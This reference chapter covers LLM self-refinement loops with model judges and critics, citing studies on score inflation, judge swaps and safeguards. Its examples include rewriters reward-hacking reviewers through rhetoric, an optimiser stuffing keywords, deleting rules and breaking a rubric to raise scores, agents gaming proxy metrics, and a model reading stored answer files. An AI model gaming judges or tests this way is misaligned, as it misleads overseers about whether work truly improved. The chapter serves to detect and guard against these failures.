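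*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a reviewer without memory to guide a model as it revised 30 machine-learning papers, 25 of which a conference had rejected. The author model could change the code and run new experiments. After five rounds, the guiding reviewer's average score had risen by 1.16 points, from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best version of each paper. The average score from a second model reviewer, whose comments the author model never saw, rose by 0.65 points, from 5.50 to 6.15.

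Vats and colleagues conclude that the papers really improved. The outside score supports this, but both gains are calculated from each paper's highest-scoring version, which exaggerates them, as it did in the first table. The outside reviewer is also a model and may have the same preferences as the first.

A judge that ranks versions correctly may still exaggerate the difference between them. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), models tidied up code that software had reconstructed from compiled programs. A judge ranked the raw and tidied versions much as a human rater did (a correlation of 0.77), but reported an improvement 2.8 times as large. The comparison covers only 20 pairs and one rater, so either the judge or the rater could be wrong about the size of the improvement.

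Part of a gain in a judge's score can come from wording alone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rewrite 120 conference submissions to sound stronger while keeping the scientific content. Five models then reviewed them. One rewrite by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the average score by 0.29 points, a second brought the gain to 0.41, and a third added little. GPT-5.5's rewrites gained only 0.08 points after three rounds. On average, giving the rewriter a review before its second attempt raised scores slightly less than having it rewrite again without one. Some of the gain may be deserved, since clearer writing makes a paper better, but a half-point rise in a loop like the one in *AppliedScientist* is weak evidence of better science.

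Li and colleagues also tried a stricter reviewing prompt that told the models not to reward presentation. It lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to rhetoric.

### Objections that disappear and objections that stay

A fault may remain after the critic stops mentioning it, so a loop that then treats it as fixed may be wrong. In *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), models revised papers in response to model-written reviews, and scores rose by roughly 0.3 points. The researchers then took 22 papers and found 230 objections that appeared in reviews of the original but not of the revision. Of these, 56 required things that rewriting could not supply, such as new baselines. Two annotators checked the other 174 and found that the revisions had addressed 81.

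Li and colleagues present this 47% as support for the higher scores. It also means that about two-thirds of the 230 objections disappeared without anyone fixing the problem. Reviews vary from run to run, so a critic may have raised different points the second time. A count of "resolved" criticisms is therefore unreliable if it includes objections just because the critic didn't repeat them.

The same study shows how selection can expose a judge's errors. The model reviewers scored model-written papers higher than human papers on the same topics. The researchers took the 15 pairs in which the model-written paper led by the most and showed them to annotators who didn't know who had written each paper. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the model-written one in 33.3%. These 30 judgments cover deliberately extreme pairs, so they don't measure the reviewers' general error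 rate, but a loop that keeps the highest scores also selects extreme cases.

Some criticisms persist through every revision, and a few of these come from flaws in the judge. Revision can't fix a low score if the reviewer undervalues that whole type of work. Human-written papers about the risks or failures of models kept getting low scores through five revisions. With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, their average fell from 5.00 to 4.75, even though the conference had accepted several of them.

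Other persistent criticisms are fair. In *AppliedScientist*, the author model resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself. Vats and colleagues checked the 17 objections to ideas that remained at the end. Fourteen cited specific earlier work, and all 23 cited papers existed and supported the objection. *HLER* (2026) reports a similar pattern in economics, where the loop's own reviewer raised its clarity score by 2.1 points but its novelty score by only 0.3. When the author model can't fix a fair objection, another round can only waste money or give the judge another chance to dismiss the objection by mistake.

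### An optimiser that finds the judge's weaknesses

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops in which one model repeatedly rewrites another model's instructions to raise that model's score. In one loop, a model looked for contract clauses that broke a company's rules, and a judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge gave higher scores to explanations that contained certain keywords, so the rewriting model changed the instructions to make every explanation begin with a paragraph full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model got no better at finding bad clauses.

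Errors around the judge can have the same effect. In another loop, a data-loading bug had labelled some contracts as compliant when they lacked required tax clauses. The model correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge marked this as wrong, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the instructions. In a third, the optimiser replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the output and silently entered a 3 out of 5 for everything. Those scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the original judge's, so the optimiser selected the broken prompt.

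These are examples from one engineer's systems and don't show how common such failures are. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier experiment by the company Weco AI that measured how often they occur in loops where agents optimise code. In 73.8% of the runs on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the agent improved the quick measurement that guided it without improving performance on the real task. So replacing the judge with a program doesn't remove the problem if the program measures the wrong thing.

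### A confident objection to a right answer

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked how individual criticisms affected the answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Three critics then reviewed the same solutions: Flash-Lite itself, a mid-sized model from another family (gpt-oss-20b), and a weak model (Llama-3.1-8B) that could solve almost none of the problems. If a critic rejected a solution, Flash-Lite revised it once. A program checked the answers, so no model judge affected the results.

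| Critic | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Answers fixed | Answers broken | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52 |
| Same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The author model's own reviews found the most wrong answers but fixed fewer of them than gpt-oss-20b's did. They also rejected 35% of the right answers. In one problem, the correct answer was 17. The critic objected that the solution wrongly assumed that 17 sets of three points give 17 different circles, and it cited a real theorem about circles and triangles. The objection was false, but the author model accepted it and changed the answer to 7.

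The author model changed its answer after only 3 of the 18 false rejections, and all three changes were wrong. The low number of broken answers therefore reflects the author model's tendency to keep its answers more than the critic's quality. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, it would have ended with 43 right answers, fewer than with no review. If a team switched to an author model that changes its answers more readily, the same critic could cause it to lose many more right answers.

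Tanveer attributes the differences to the critics' capability, but each critic also came from a different family, so the study can't separate the effect of capability from that of independence. The difference between 64 and 58 right answers could be due to chance, although the difference in false rejections almost certainly is not. 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unusable and were counted as acceptances, which may have hidden both false and correct rejections.

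This pipeline had no separate judge. A judge could have helped most with the author model's own reviews, where 18 of 59 rejections were false, compared with 1 of 28 for gpt-oss-20b. Switching to gpt-oss-20b as the critic removed nearly all the false rejections but raised token use from about 2,200 to 3,500 per problem.

### Looking for trick questions everywhere

Telling a model to be more critical can also make it doubt good answers. Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Critique*, added the sentence "Distinguish trick questions if needed" to eight methods of prompting GPT-3.5-Turbo. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell with all eight. It fell from 70.4% to 60.2% with simple step-by-step prompting, and from 75.9% to 18.2% with a method in which the model criticises and revises its own answer. On a second test of 50 questions with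 misleading premises, six methods did worse and two did the same.

Their remedy separates assessment from correction. One call to the model answers the question. A second call, the monitoring step, assesses whether the answer is valid but may not change it. A third criticises and corrects the answer based on that assessment, and a fourth combines the results. The method scored 94.1% on TruthfulQA, but only 75.3% without the monitoring step. The four calls cost about $2.00 per 1,000 questions, compared with $0.40 for step-by-step prompting.

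The experiment doesn't quite support Hou and colleagues' conclusion that the placement of the criticism matters and not its wording, because the new method also uses longer prompts and more calls. To test placement alone, they would have had to move the same sentence into a separate step. The added sentence may also have made the model's answers evasive, and a grader could mark those wrong even if the model could have answered correctly. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also several generations old, and with Claude Opus 4.6 the four-step method gained only 4.5 points over asking the question directly.

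The remedy resembles the critic and judge setup in this reference, where the judge can reject a criticism but can't rewrite the work. The experiment is a reason to keep that restriction and to avoid adding general warnings to the author model's prompt.

### Replacing the judge

A loop may behave differently because someone has changed the judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, an audit from July 2026, compares larger and smaller Qwen3 models and successive MiniMax releases on four sets of human-labelled judgments. Only two of the 18 steps from one model to the next brought a clear improvement, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the second smallest. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points, and no judge was best on all four sets.

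Replacing a judge with another of similar accuracy can still change many verdicts. If each is right on 90% of the items, they can disagree on as many as 20%. A cut-off or an error correction that suits the old judge may then be wrong for the new one. In an extreme case, the vendor's upgrade made MagicSchool's fact check fail most answers overnight.

A team that changes judges can reuse its old human ratings if the rubric is the same, running the new judge on the old items and comparing it with the old judge. Suppose the two judges disagree on 20 of 200 items. If the new one is right on 12 of those, the difference could easily be chance. It would need to be right on about 15 to be convincing. The team needs new ratings when the items or the question have changed. The schedule below follows from this reasoning, but nobody has tested it as a procedure.

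| What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, its prompt or the program that reads its verdicts | Run the judge on the old items, then rate a small sample from the loop |
| The critic or author model, or their instructions | Collect new ratings, because the criticisms will be different |
| The kind of work | Collect new ratings |
| The rubric | Collect new ratings, because the old ones answer a different question |
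| Only the share of items that the judge flags | Run the judge on the old items; if its verdicts are the same, the criticisms have changed and need new ratings |

The last row requires a limit for normal variation. The stronger judge in the earlier examples flags 20.5% of items when 15% of them overreach. In a batch of 400 items, chance alone can move that share by about four points either way, so a larger change is worth checking.

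The share the judge flags can stay steady while overreach grows. If overreach doubled to 30% and the catch rate fell from 0.80 to 0.45, the judge would still flag 20.5%. This could happen if the critic learned to make its false criticisms more convincing. A team should therefore collect some ratings at regular intervals, even when nothing seems to have changed.

### Safeguards and their costs

The costs in hours assume the pace of the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study.

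| Safeguard | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use a judge from another model family | A second provider, and sometimes more tokens | One small test, of critics and not of judges |
| Show the judge only the current version | None, though a program then has to track repeated criticisms | Tested on essays with models from 2023 |
| Have people rate samples of the loop's own output | About eight hours per 50 items | Reasoned |
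| Keep the best earlier draft | Storage, and two comparisons per round | Tested, mostly with models as graders |
| Set a hard cap on rounds | Some late improvements | Tested in several loops, but the best cap varies |
| Send uncertain cases to people | About eight hours if 50 items in 1,000 are uncertain | Reasoned |
| Let simple programs veto changes | Very little computing, but someone has to write the rules | Used in one set of loops, without a comparison |
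| Plant false criticisms as alarms | A few extra items per batch | Reasoned, from a similar alarm that worked |

A judge from another model family helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that juries gained little from repeated votes by the same model. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 judge raised its accuracy on one test from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries that mixed families also did worse than they would have if their judges' errors had been independent, so adding a second family can't replace human ratings.

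The human sample should come from the loop's later rounds and include both criticisms the judge approved and ones it dismissed. It should also include the final drafts, because selection affects those most. Fifty ratings are enough for a rough warning. If people find no overreach in 50 randomly chosen criticisms that the judge approved, the true share could still be as high as about 6%. The team should not use these items to tune the judge, because they would then no longer be an independent check. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 software projects until it matched the reference scores 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 projects it matched them only 51.9% of the time.

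Keeping the best earlier draft protects against a bad last round. In an experiment by Cayir and colleagues, a judge had to approve each revision, and the fifth revision beat the original answer every time. But if the same judge guides the revisions and picks the best draft, its blind spots affect both decisions. A different judge, or a person who sees only the two or three leading drafts, should make the final choice.

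When revision changes only the text, current evidence suggests a hard cap of a few rounds, since most of the gain from rhetorical rewriting came within two. A loop that runs new experiments may need more, since the scores in *AppliedScientist* kept rising over its five rounds. Those five rounds cost about $65 and took about nine hours per paper, so a cap also limits spending.

Sending uncertain cases to people works only if the judge's uncertainty predicts its errors. If a team runs the judge three times and sends people only the items with split votes, it will miss errors that the judge makes every time. The objection that turned 17 into 7, for example, was made confidently. People should therefore also review every criticism that would change a main conclusion, along with a few random items on which the votes agreed.

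Wahi's loops let simple programs overrule a model reviewer. Over about 50 rounds of revising instructions, the programs rejected or reversed 13 changes. The model reviewer had approved six of these, which then lowered the measured results, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two others broke a limit that was stricter than the one in the optimiser's instructions, so the programs' rules have to match the models' instructions. In a refinement loop, a program could check that every quotation in a criticism appears in the work and that the author model has edited only the relevant passages.

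The idea of a planted alarm came from an accident in one of Wahi's test sets. The reference answer for one case called a full stop a serious violation, so no model could pass it by honest analysis. A model that scored 47 out of 47 turned out to have read the answers from stored files, and it scored 68.1% without access to them. For a judge of critiques, the equivalent is a false criticism that a person has written and checked in advance. If the judge approves it, the loop should pause before the author model acts on the rest of that batch.
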